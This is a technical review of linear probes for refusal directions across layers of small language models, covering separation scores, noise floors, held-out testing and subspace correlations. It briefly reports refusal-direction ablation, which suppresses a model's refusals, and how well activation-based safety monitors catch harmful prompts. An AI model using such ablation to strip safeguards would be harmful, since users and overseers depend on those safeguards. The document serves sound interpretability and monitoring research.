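# Linear probes for refusal directions across the layers of small language models: telling signal from noise

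## What a refusal probe measures

A refusal probe is a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input. To build one, researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes), and look for a direction in activation space that separates the two sets. They call this the refusal direction because chat models refuse most of the harmful requests and answer most of the harmless ones. Repeating the measurement at every layer gives a curve that seems to show where in the model refusal develops.

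The recipe almost always returns a direction, though, because two different sets of prompts rarely have exactly the same average activation in any model. That direction may not have anything to do with refusing, and the connection is least obvious in a model not trained to refuse.

### The residual stream, token positions and the chat template

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token position carries a vector that starts as a fixed code for the token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block and a small feed-forward network (an MLP). Both take a linear projection of the stream as input and add their result back into it, so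 the stream after ten layers is the original code plus everything those layers added. In small models, the stream has hundreds of dimensions. An activation is the stream's value at one layer and one token position for one prompt.

The residual stream has no preferred axes, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate the model's matrices to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions rather than single coordinates. Whatever a layer adds to the stream also stays there until a later layer removes it, so probes that score well at layers 8 to 14 may all be detecting a single contribution from layer 8.

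In these models, information moves between token positions only through attention, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "How do I kill a Python process?", the activation at "kill" cannot reflect the word "process", which comes later. Probes therefore usually use the activation at the last token, which can reflect the whole request.

The last token depends on whether the model is a base model or an instruction-tuned one. A base model has only learned to predict text from a large corpus. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on conversations, usually with safety training that teaches it to refuse some requests. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that both kinds of model continue a sequence of tokens. A chat template formats a conversation as one string, with control tokens that mark whose turn it is. Many templates add a few tokens after the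 user's request, the last of them marking the start of the assistant's reply. Without these tokens, the model may continue writing the user's message.

In an instruction-tuned model, a researcher can take the activation at the last word of the request or at any template token after it. In a base model, the researcher can use the last word of plain text or add a template, but pre-training did not teach the model to treat the template as a cue to reply.

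### From two sets of prompts to one score per layer

The basic measurement needs no training. At a given layer and token position, we average the model's activations over all the harmful prompts to get m₁ and over all the harmless prompts to get m₀. We then compute r = m₁ − m₀ and divide r by its length to get the difference-in-means direction. Next, we take prompts that were not used in the averages and project each one's activation onto this direction by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. This gives a single number for each prompt. We compute the layer's separation score using a formula for how far the harmful prompts' numbers lie from the harmless prompts' numbers, then repeat the procedure at the next layer.

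A two-dimensional example can be worked by hand. Suppose four harmless prompts have activations (−6, 0), (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (6, 0), and four harmful ones have (−3, 4), (1, 4), (5, 4) and (9, 4). The first coordinate tracks something irrelevant, such as prompt length. The two means are (0, 0) and (3, 4). Dividing their difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The midpoint of the means projects to 2.5 on this direction, which serves as the threshold.

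Now three fresh prompts arrive:

- A harmful one at (4, 3) projects to 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8. Its margin, the signed distance from the threshold, is +2.3.
- A harmless one at (1, 1) projects to 1.4, a margin of −1.1.
- A harmless but long one at (7, 1) projects to 5.0, a margin of +2.5. The probe puts it on the harmful side, and further in than the prompt that really is harmful.

The alternative is to train a logistic-regression probe, which computes σ(w·x + b), where x is the activation and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until the output is near 1 for harmful prompts and near 0 for harmless ones. On the toy data, w ends up pointing along (0, 1), because the second coordinate alone separates the classes. The trained probe classifies all eight fitting prompts and all three fresh ones correctly, while the difference in means misclassifies two of the eight fitting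 prompts, the harmless one at (6, 0) and the harmful one at (−3, 4).

Logistic regression is a better classifier here than the difference in means, but it is worse at finding how harmfulness changes an activation. In the toy data, each harmless prompt has a harmful twin exactly (3, 4) away, and the trained direction is 37 degrees off that line. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which studied true and false statements, uses a similar case to argue against logistic regression for finding feature directions. Its difference-in-means probes were about as accurate as the trained ones, and their directions had more causal effect on what the models wrote. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression and a linear support vector machine reached the highest accuracies, while the difference in means had reasonable accuracy. Both results concern truth, so applying them to refusal requires assuming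 that refusal behaves similarly.

Logistic regression and the difference in means are more alike than the toy example suggests. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions* (2026) gives typical settings for logistic regression: centred activations, no bias term, 1,000 training steps, a 70/30 split between training and test prompts, and a weight decay of 0.1, which penalises large weights. If that penalty is heavy enough and each class has equally many prompts, the trained direction becomes the difference in means, because when the weights w are near zero, the loss falls fastest along m₁ − m₀. Two published probes may therefore differ only because of a setting. Both methods need fresh test prompts. With 256 fitting prompts in a thousand dimensions, logistic regression can almost always separate them perfectly, however they are labelled.

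### How Arditi and colleagues chose a direction

Later papers copy the version of this method that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues used in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Only Qwen 1.8B and Gemma 2B are small, meaning at most about 3 billion parameters. The team averaged activations over 128 harmful instructions from public safety benchmarks and over 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They then computed the difference between the two means at every layer and every template token after the request, so a model with 18 layers and five such tokens yields 90 candidate directions.

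They chose the candidate by its effect on the model's behaviour rather than by how well it separated the prompts. On 32 further prompts of each kind, they tested whether removing the direction from the activations reduced refusals, whether adding it caused refusals on harmless prompts, and whether the model otherwise responded to harmless prompts as before. They also excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only make the opening word of a refusal more likely. The chosen direction shifted refusal in all 13 models. A survey that ranks layers by separation measures something different, so it may pick a different layer.

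The selected directions came from different token positions and layers. In nine models the direction came from the last token, and in the other four it came from two to five tokens before the end of the template. Qwen 1.8B's came from layer 15 of 24 and Gemma 2B's from layer 10 of 18. Among the largest models, Llama-2 70B's came from about a quarter of the way up and Qwen 72B's from more than three quarters. Later work often skips the search over positions and layers. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) takes directions from the last token of 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, at three depths set in advance as fractions of the layer count.

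### Three things "linearly represented" can mean

Papers that report a refusal direction tend to conclude that the model "linearly represents" refusal. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the general idea "not one hypothesis but a family", and interpreting a refusal probe requires distinguishing at least three of these hypotheses.

The weakest claim is decodability, which means that some linear rule tells the classes apart. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that even this claim is neither true nor false until one specifies the model, the location in the model, the feature and the data. It then says that some linear map from activations to labels keeps the average error below a stated tolerance. The choice of feature can determine whether a probe succeeds. Their example is a small model that earlier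 researchers had trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, whereas probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 per cent at the fourth of seven layers. Someone who had tried only the first labelling could easily have concluded that the model held no linear record of the board. A probe for "refused" may likewise score low because its labels don't match the distinctions the model encodes.

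A stronger claim is that the concept has a stable direction. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), a study of image models, separates the two claims formally. A concept has a direction if changing only that concept in the input always shifts the activation along the same vector, by whatever amount. Both claims hold in the toy data, but the vector that decodes best is (0, 1), while the shift is (3, 4). Decoding and direction can also differ in real models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on base models and applied them to later models derived from these. The probes sorted prompts about as well as before, although the direction had turned by up to 35 degrees. Refusals also need not all share a direction. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) computed a direction from harmless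 prompts that models wrongly refuse, and found that it diverged from the direction of Arditi and colleagues and changed from layer to layer.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the direction, meaning that the later computation producing its output depends on it. No probe can establish this, however accurate, because a probe only relates prompts to activations. Lee and colleagues call that relation the formation of a representation, and they reserve "use" for cases where changing the activation changes the output correspondingly. Arditi and colleagues test for use in their selection step. A curve of separation scores is evidence only of decodability, unless the researcher also checks that the direction is stable across prompts and datasets.

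### Harmful content and the decision to refuse

A request's harmfulness label comes from a person or a benchmark and stays the same whichever model receives the request. Refusal, by contrast, is a property of the model's response. Arditi and colleagues detect it by searching the response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", or, with less compute, by measuring the probability that the response starts with a token typical of refusals.

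In most data, harmful prompts and refusals go together, and researchers often make sure that they do. Arditi and colleagues removed from their validation and test sets the harmful prompts that a model seemed unlikely to refuse and the harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse. This makes sense for a study of what changes refusal, but it means that a detector of harm and a detector of refusal would give the same answers on the remaining prompts. Arditi and colleagues say that the meaning of their directions remains unclear and that "harm" or "danger" might be a better name.

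Telling whether a probe measures harmfulness or refusal requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collected both kinds for three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, well above the small range. At the last token of the request, activations mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, while at the last template token they mostly grouped by whether the model refused. The paper therefore defines a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. On Llama 2, the cosine between these directions averaged only about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), which compares 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, makes a similar distinction. It uses a logistic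 probe on harmful and harmless labels to measure the recognition of harm, and a separate measure for the writing of a refusal.

Refusal is harder to probe in base models. Without a chat template, the natural place to probe is the last word of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness rather than refusal. The labels can only be "harmful" and "harmless", because a model that merely continues text doesn't refuse consistently enough to compare them with its behavior. A researcher can still compute a "refusal direction" in a base model using the same arithmetic as in a chat model.

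A layer-by-layer curve of probe scores is limited evidence about refusal. A weak score may be noise, no higher than the same procedure would reach with a direction that carries no information. A strong score may be real but reflect harmful content, subject matter or wording instead of refusal. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* gives an example of the second problem. Its base-model probes clearly beat a classifier that used only the words on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, the probes lost much of that lead and flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the benign prompts that only sounded harmful.

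## Separation scores and the values that noise can produce

"Separation score" has no agreed formula. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, use the name for a difference between two average cosines. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, use it for how much a model's output changes when a piece of text moves from the instructions to the data. Their score does not involve activations. D-prime has a standard definition, but it can also be applied to different measurements. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses it for how well a model's refusals distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones, while a probe study uses it for how well a projection distinguishes them.

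To interpret a layer-by-layer curve, readers therefore need to know the score's formula and whether the score was computed on the same prompts used to find the direction. Reusing those prompts can distort the score more than any choice of formula.

### Raw gaps and cosines

The simplest separation score is the raw mean gap, which is the difference between the two class means after both are projected onto the direction. *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2013) shows that if the direction is the difference in means and the same prompts are used to compute both the direction and the gap, the gap equals the distance between the two means. In the earlier toy data, where the harmless activations average (0, 0) and the harmful ones average (3, 4), the gap is 5.

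Activations get longer with depth, which makes raw gaps hard to compare across layers. In the common "pre-norm" design, each block normalises its own input but nothing rescales the stream itself, so its length (its norm) has no upper bound, as *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) points out. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that norms grew exponentially with depth in every model it tested. If activations at layer 12 are twice as long as at layer 6 and nothing else has changed, the raw gap doubles. Raw gaps can therefore grow towards the last layers even if the classes never become easier to tell apart. Comparisons between models have the same problem, since norms also grow with model size according to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026). That paper and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) both add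 directions to activations and express the amount added as a fraction of the activation's norm.

The cosine gap divides each activation's projection onto the direction by the activation's norm. D'Incà and colleagues average the resulting cosines over the unsafe inputs and subtract the average over the safe ones. Activations within one layer have similar norms, so the cosine gap is roughly the raw gap divided by the layer's typical norm. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured eight models, including Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and found that beyond the first three layers the standard deviation of the norms was at most 14.6 per cent of their mean. Dividing by the norm loses little information. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), probes trained on activations scaled to length one were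 about as accurate as probes trained on raw activations, and probes trained only on the norm were near chance.

However, the norm includes whatever all the prompts have in common. If we give all eight toy activations a third coordinate of 100, the raw gap is still 5 and the classes overlap exactly as before, but the cosine gap drops from 0.76 to 0.05. D'Incà and colleagues saw this effect with image inputs in three multimodal models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their scores were low and increased only after they subtracted the average activation of some randomly coloured images. Subtracting one fixed vector from every activation cannot change the raw gap along a given direction, so the increase came entirely from the norms in the denominator. If the shared component is larger at some layers than at others, the cosine gap will dip there for reasons unrelated to harm.

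*COSMIC* (2025) uses a related score. It computes the cosine similarity between harmful and harmless activations at each layer and keeps the 10 per cent of layers where similarity is lowest. Similarity was abnormally high in Gemma-2-27B-IT, which is much larger than the small models covered here, and *COSMIC* suggests that this may make a good refusal direction very hard to extract. That may be right, but a large mean shared by both classes would also produce high similarity, and it cancels when one class average is subtracted from the other.

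A single outlier coordinate can have the same effect as a shared mean. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) shows algebraically that, in video models, growth in one coordinate increases the normalisation denominator and so shrinks every other normalised coordinate. The same algebra applies to language models.

### Gaps measured against the spread

D-prime avoids both problems by dividing the gap by the spread of the projections instead of by the norm. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula:

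d′ = |mean₁ − mean₀| / √(½(var₁ + var₀))

For the toy data this is 5/√9.6, or about 1.6. Doubling every activation leaves it unchanged, and so does the extra coordinate of 100.

An outlier coordinate that varies between prompts can greatly reduce d-prime. Suppose the classes differ by 2 in one coordinate with a standard deviation of 1, giving a d-prime of 2 along that coordinate. A second coordinate carries no information but has a standard deviation of 50. With 100 prompts per class, the two sample means will typically differ by about 7 in the second coordinate by chance, so the difference-in-means direction points mostly along it. On fresh prompts, d-prime along that direction is about 0.01, even though the activations still contain the information and projecting onto the first coordinate would recover all of it.

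D-prime also responds to differences in spread. Wei and colleagues drew two samples of 50 points in 1,000 dimensions with identical means, one from a normal distribution and one from a heavier-tailed distribution. The raw gap between the samples was no larger than the gaps they got after shuffling the labels, but the gap divided by its estimated standard error was much larger than it was after shuffling. Harmful prompts from one narrow benchmark and harmless prompts from a broad collection could plausibly differ in spread too.

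Along one direction, the Fisher ratio is the squared gap divided by the sum of the two variances, which equals d′²/2. Squaring makes peaks look sharper. For example, layers with d-primes of 1 and 3 have Fisher ratios of 0.5 and 4.5. Another version, for whole activation vectors, sums the squared gaps over all coordinates and divides by the summed variances. In a space of 2,048 equally variable dimensions, a shift of two standard deviations gives a ratio of 2 along the direction of the shift but only about 0.001 over the whole vector. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a Fisher ratio from activation vectors at each layer and reports a peak of 2.65 at layer 21 for prompts about harmful actions. Comparing that number with another paper's requires checking which version each paper used.

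### Rankings and thresholds

AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or shifting the scale doesn't change it. In the toy data, the harmful prompt scores higher in 15 of the 16 harmful–harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.94.

For normal distributions with equal variances, AUROC follows from d-prime. Subtract a random harmless score from a random harmful one. The result is normal, its mean is the gap, and its variance is twice the within-class variance. It is therefore positive with probability

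AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

A monitor that screens every request needs a different measure, the true-positive rate at 1 per cent false positives, because even a small share of false positives makes it unusable. This rate is the share of harmful prompts that score above a threshold that only 1 per cent of harmless prompts exceed. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* gives the equal-variance formula for the true-positive rate at any false-positive rate. At 1 per cent, the formula is Φ(d′ − 2.33).

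| d-prime | AUROC | True-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% |

AUROC cannot exceed 1, so it barely rises between a d-prime of 3 and one of 4, while the share of harmful prompts caught rises from three quarters to nearly all. A curve that flattens out at 0.99 from layer 8 onwards may therefore hide large changes in separation. Across 12 small models, Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that two ways of fitting a direction differed by 0.007 in mean AUROC but by 0.09 in mean true-positive rate.

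The true-positive rate depends heavily on the tail of the harmless distribution, where the normal assumption is weakest. A 9-billion-parameter safety classifier in Llorente-Saguer's comparison had an AUROC of 0.94, for which the formulas above predict a true-positive rate of about 45 per cent, but the measured rate was 30 per cent. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measured the threshold directly, using 10,000 benign prompts and a model with more than 40 layers. The threshold was 2.11 standard deviations above the benign mean on a harmfulness direction and 3.44 on a refusal direction, compared with 2.33 for a normal distribution. If the harmful prompts' scores were normally distributed with a d-prime of 3, those two thresholds would catch 81 and 33 per cent of them. Estimating the rate also requires many harmless prompts, since with only 100 the highest-scoring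 one more or less sets the threshold.

### What noise alone produces

All of these formulas can be applied to the prompts used to build the direction. The idealised calculation below shows the scores this gives when the "harmful" and "harmless" prompts come from the same distribution, so that there is no real difference to find. It assumes n independent prompts per class and activations with D independent, normally distributed coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1.

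In any one coordinate, each class mean has a variance of 1/n, so the difference between the two means has a variance of 2/n. With 100 prompts per class, the means typically differ by about 0.14 in each coordinate. The squared length of the difference vector is the sum of D such squared differences, or about 2D/n. The vector's length is therefore about √(2D/n), which is also the raw gap between the class means along the fitted direction.

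The spread along that direction remains about 1. For normal data, the deviations of individual prompts from their own class mean are independent of the means, and therefore of the direction built from them. Dividing the gap by the spread gives

d′ (same prompts, pure noise) ≈ √(2D/n)

For D = 2,048, a common width for small models, and n = 100, this is √40.96 = 6.4, which corresponds to an AUROC above 0.9999. A direction fixed before anyone looked at the prompts would typically score around 0.1, because it would reflect only one chance difference. The fitted direction adds up 2,048 of these differences, each with its sign chosen to increase the separation.

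Wei and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a trained linear classifier. They drew two samples of 50 points from the same normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions, and the samples looked very well separated along the classifier's direction. For a difference in means with the same sample size and number of dimensions, the formula above gives a d-prime of 6.3.

If the class means really differ by a vector of length 2, a researcher who knew the true direction would measure a d-prime of 2 and an AUROC of 0.92. The chance differences are unrelated to the true one, so the squared lengths add, and the score on the fitting prompts becomes √(4 + 2D/n). At n = 100 this is √44.96 = 6.7. A substantial real difference has raised the score only from 6.4 to 6.7, which is too small a change to pick out on a layer curve, so in-sample separation of this kind is almost no evidence that the classes differ.

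### Held-out prompts and sample size

Scoring fresh prompts removes the inflation. Their activations owe nothing to the chance differences in the fitting set, so they differ along the fitted direction only to the extent that this direction overlaps with the true one. The true difference has a squared length of 4 and the fitted vector a length of √(4 + 2D/n), so the gap on fresh prompts, and with it d-prime, is about

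d′ (fresh prompts) ≈ 4 / √(4 + 2D/n)

When there is no real difference, the numerator is zero, as it should be. As the number of prompts grows, both formulas converge to the true value, 2. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (Dobriban and Wager, 2015) proves a more general result for the classifier based on the difference in means. For uncorrelated dimensions, doubling the margin in its theorem gives this formula.

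The table shows both scores for D = 2,048 and a true d-prime of 2.

| Prompts per class | Fitting prompts, pure noise | Fitting prompts, real difference | Fresh prompts, real difference | AUROC on fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 11.3 | 11.5 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.41 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.64 | 2.1 | 1.90 | 0.91 |

The two kinds of score move in opposite directions. A smaller fitting set makes the in-sample result look better and the direction worse.

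The held-out AUROC of 0.66 here comes from a difference that would give 0.92 if the direction were known, and the shortfall is entirely estimation error. With a true d-prime of 1 and 100 fitting prompts per class, the expected held-out AUROC is only 0.54. Its standard error with 100 test prompts per class is about 0.04, so the result would be indistinguishable from chance. Fan and Fan (2008) prove in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* that errors in the estimated means can accumulate over so many dimensions that classification is no better than guessing, even when perfect classification is possible. A low held-out score can therefore mean either that the layer contains no signal or that the researcher had too few prompts to find the direction. Fitting on more prompts and checking whether the score rises helps distinguish the two.

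Under the same assumptions, if a paper reports both scores, the reader can estimate the true d-prime as the square root of their product. For example, scores of 6.7 and 0.60 multiply to about 4, which gives a true d-prime of about 2. With real activations, this estimate is only rough.

Some studies score the same prompts they used to fit the direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* builds mean-difference directions from 250 pairs of activations in Llama 2 7B Chat, which is above the small range, and computes d-prime on those same activations. With 4,096 independent dimensions and unpaired prompts, noise alone would give a d-prime of 5.7. The actual floor is probably much lower, because both members of a pair contain the same question, so most of the variation between questions cancels. The study uses d-prime mainly to compare 36 datasets of equal size.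 It also tests on 500 separate prompts whether adding each direction changes the model's answers, and steering worked more reliably on datasets with a higher d-prime. The comparison between datasets is sound, but the absolute values cannot show that a behaviour has a direction.

The same work offers a way to judge whether n is large enough, which is to compare directions computed from subsets with one computed from all 500 pairs. For most of the datasets, a subset of 100 pairs already gave a cosine above 0.9. Some of this agreement is automatic because the subset is part of the 500, but pure noise would give a cosine of only √(100/500), or about 0.45. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on the same data, found that directions from 5 to 30 samples varied widely, while directions from 200 to 500 agreed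 almost perfectly. Comparing directions from two disjoint sets of prompts is a cleaner test, because noise alone would give a cosine near zero.

Held-out prompts used to choose a layer, like the prompts used to fit the direction, can no longer provide an independent test. Llorente-Saguer fits the direction on 100 prompts per class, chooses the layer on another 50 per class, and evaluates on the remaining prompts, including three datasets used in neither step.

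### Correlated dimensions and the participation ratio

In real activations, the 2,048 coordinates are correlated and have different variances, so some combinations of them vary a great deal between prompts while others hardly vary. Rotating the space to its principal axes makes the coordinates uncorrelated, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The noise calculation then needs two changes.

The chance difference between the means now has a variance of 2λ/n along each axis, so its squared length is about (2/n)Σλ. The spread along the fitted direction also changes, because that direction leans towards the axes with the largest variance, where chance differences are biggest. The variance of the projections is a weighted average of the λ's with weights proportional to the λ's themselves, which is Σλ²/Σλ. Dividing the squared gap by this variance gives

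d′² ≈ (2/n) × (Σλ)²/Σλ²

The last factor is the participation ratio, which equals k when k axes share all the variance equally, and so equals D when all D variances are equal. It therefore replaces D in the noise formula. With 100 prompts per class, a layer with a participation ratio of 50 has an in-sample noise floor of about 1.0, instead of the 6.4 that D would give. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) compares the ratio across the layers of its models. Because the noise floor can vary with the ratio from layer to layer, an in-sample curve could peak even if no layer distinguished the classes.

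The participation ratio is very sensitive to outliers. If 2,047 coordinates have a variance of 1 and one has a variance of 2,047 (a standard deviation of about 45), the ratio is about 4. The noise formula replaces random sums with their averages, so it becomes rough when so few axes matter, but in this example the in-sample score from noise would usually be near 0.3.

A low participation ratio does not always make the real direction easier to find. On fresh prompts, the ratio can replace D only if the true difference lies mostly along the high-variance axes, as the noise does. In that case, with a ratio of 50, 100 prompts per class and a true d-prime of 2, the held-out score is about 1.8. If the true difference is spread evenly over all 2,048 axes, Dobriban and Wager's theorem gives about 0.1, because the fitted direction is still weighted towards the high-variance axes while most of the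 signal is elsewhere. In Dobriban and Wager's worst case for the difference in means, the variances are as unequal as possible. Giving less weight to the noisy axes would help, but estimating the covariance matrix needed for this also takes many prompts.

### Why the angle between two directions does not settle separation

When the axes are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the held-out d-prime is the true d-prime times the cosine between the fitted and the true direction. At n = 100 in the table above, that cosine is 0.30. This rule doesn't carry over to unequal variances, where two directions with a high cosine can differ in how well they separate the classes, and two directions nearly at right angles can both separate them well. Dobriban and Wager show that classification error depends on an angle in which each axis counts in proportion to its variance, and this can be very different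 from the ordinary angle.

The cosine between two directions doesn't determine how close their d-prime values are, as an example with three coordinates shows. The class means differ by 2 in the first coordinate, which has a standard deviation of 1, and not at all in the other two, which have standard deviations of 10 and 0.01. Along the first coordinate, d-prime is 2. Tilting the direction slightly towards the second coordinate, to (0.98, 0.20, 0), lowers d-prime to 0.88, although the cosine with the original direction is 0.98. Tilting the original direction almost all the way to the third coordinate instead, to (0.20, 0, 0.98), leaves d-prime at 2.0, although the cosine is only 0.20.

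Llorente-Saguer compared two directions in four small instruction-tuned models. One came from activations at the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, and the other from the maximum of each activation coordinate over the prompt's content tokens. The directions were about 73 degrees apart, yet each still separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99 when applied to activations extracted the other way. They are still related, since an angle of 73 degrees corresponds to a cosine of 0.29, roughly ten times the typical cosine between two random directions in a thousand dimensions.

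The choice of direction and score can change the shape of a layer curve. In the three Qwen2.5 models in that study, scores from projections fell below an AUROC of 0.80 between layers 2 and 20, while a score based on the angle to a separately fitted direction stayed above 0.95 throughout. A low stretch in a projection curve is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast for truth. When Llama-3B judged claims in Arabic, its own verdict, which is a projection onto a single direction, had an AUROC of 0.52, while a linear probe trained on its activations reached 0.87.

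## One direction or several: what margin correlations can show

When a single direction misses information that the activations contain, several directions together may recover it. The weighted sums of k directions make up a subspace of up to k dimensions. To test whether refusal needs more than one direction, a researcher can compute two margins for every prompt, one from the single direction and one from the subspace, and correlate them at each layer. The correlation alone is not proof either way, because simple algebra can force it to 1 even when refusal takes several directions, and variance unrelated to harm can lower it even when one direction is enough.

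### Defining the subspace and the correlation

Researchers build these subspaces in different ways. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, subtracts the average harmless activation from each harmful activation and takes the principal axes of the differences. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, train a probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, from racial hate to employment scams, and take the span of the 55 weight vectors. *EmoRSS* (2026) starts from a refusal direction and collects the directions closest to it from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

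The single-versus-subspace margin correlation isn't a standard measure, so it needs a definition. With r = m₁ − m₀ as before, and c for the midpoint between the class means, the single-direction margin of an activation x is

s(x) = r·(x − c) / |r|

The subspace margin S(x) is any signed score that depends only on the part of x inside the subspace and is positive on the harmful side. The measure is the Pearson correlation between s and S across the prompts at one layer. A published value means little unless the paper also reports how the subspace was built, the formula for S, whether the prompts were held out, and whether both classes were pooled in one correlation.

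### A correlation of 1 by construction

A natural choice for S is the nearest-centroid margin. Project the activation and both class means into the subspace, giving z, z₁ and z₀, and compare the squared distances:

S(x) = |z − z₀|² − |z − z₁|²

Multiplying out the squares cancels |z|² and leaves

S(x) = 2(z₁ − z₀)·(z − ½(z₁ + z₀))

Now suppose that the subspace contains r. Projection leaves r as it is, so z₁ − z₀ = r. Whatever part of x lies outside the subspace is at right angles to r and contributes nothing to the product. The subspace margin is then

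S(x) = 2r·(x − c) = 2|r| s(x)

which is the single-direction margin times a constant, so the correlation is exactly 1.

The toy data from earlier confirm this. The mean difference was (3, 4), with length 5, and the whole plane is a two-dimensional subspace that contains it. The fresh prompt at (4, 3) had a margin of +2.3. Its squared distances to the two means are 25 and 2, so S = 23, ten times the margin. The same ratio holds for the prompts at (1, 1) and (7, 1), where S is −11 and 25 and the margins are −1.1 and +2.5.

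The derivation holds for any k, even if the labels are meaningless. If we shuffle the labels, compute a mean difference from the shuffled classes and add any four other axes, the correlation is still 1. If we use plain distances instead of squared ones, the margins are no longer exactly proportional, but each keeps its sign.

If a subspace nearly contains r, the correlation is only slightly below 1. For uncorrelated axes of equal variance, the correlation within a class equals the cosine between r and its projection into the subspace. The *EmoRSS* recipe selects directions for their similarity to the refusal direction, so a high correlation would partly result from that selection. With principal axes, a large r dominates the first axis unless the average of the differences is subtracted first. After that subtraction, the axes describe only how harmful prompts differ from one another and may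 miss r altogether.

### What happens when both classes go into one correlation

Another common choice for S is the sum of the coordinates along several axes. Suppose S sums the coordinates along five axes, which are independent and have equal variance, and only the first axis, which is also the single direction, separates the classes. Among harmful prompts alone, or harmless prompts alone, s accounts for one fifth of the variance of S, so the correlation between s and S is 1/√5, or about 0.45.

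Putting both classes into one calculation adds the gap between them to both margins. With equally many prompts per class, and within-class variances of 1, the gap contributes d′²/4 to the variance of s, to the variance of S and to their covariance. The pooled correlation is

√((1 + d′²/4) / (5 + d′²/4))

The pooled correlation between the two margins rises from 0.45 at a d-prime of 0 to 0.58 at 2 and 0.75 at 4, while the within-class correlation stays at 0.45.

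The pooled correlation will therefore tend to be higher at layers where the classes separate better. If the correlation and the separation score both peak at layer 12, the correlation peak may only reflect that separation, so it isn't enough to show that refusal becomes one-dimensional there. Subtracting each class's average from both margins before correlating them removes this effect.

### Held-out gain is the better question

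Even the within-class correlation does not determine whether a subspace helps. If, as before, only the first of the five axes separates the classes, with a d-prime of 2, that axis alone has an AUROC of 0.92, and the sum of all five has an AUROC of 0.74 because the other four add only noise. If each axis instead separates the classes with a d-prime of 1, the first axis alone reaches 0.76 and the sum reaches 0.94. The within-class correlation is 0.45 in both cases, even though using the subspace lowers the AUROC substantially in the first and raises it substantially in the second.

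It's more useful to test whether the subspace classifies new prompts better than the single direction does. The researcher fits both on the same prompts, chooses the subspace's dimension k on a second set and compares the scores on a third. The researcher can also compare the subspace with one of the same size built from random axes. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) includes such a control in a different setting, the training of Llama-2-7B-Chat. It compares a subspace computed from harmful examples with a random one of equal rank and with one computed from benign examples.

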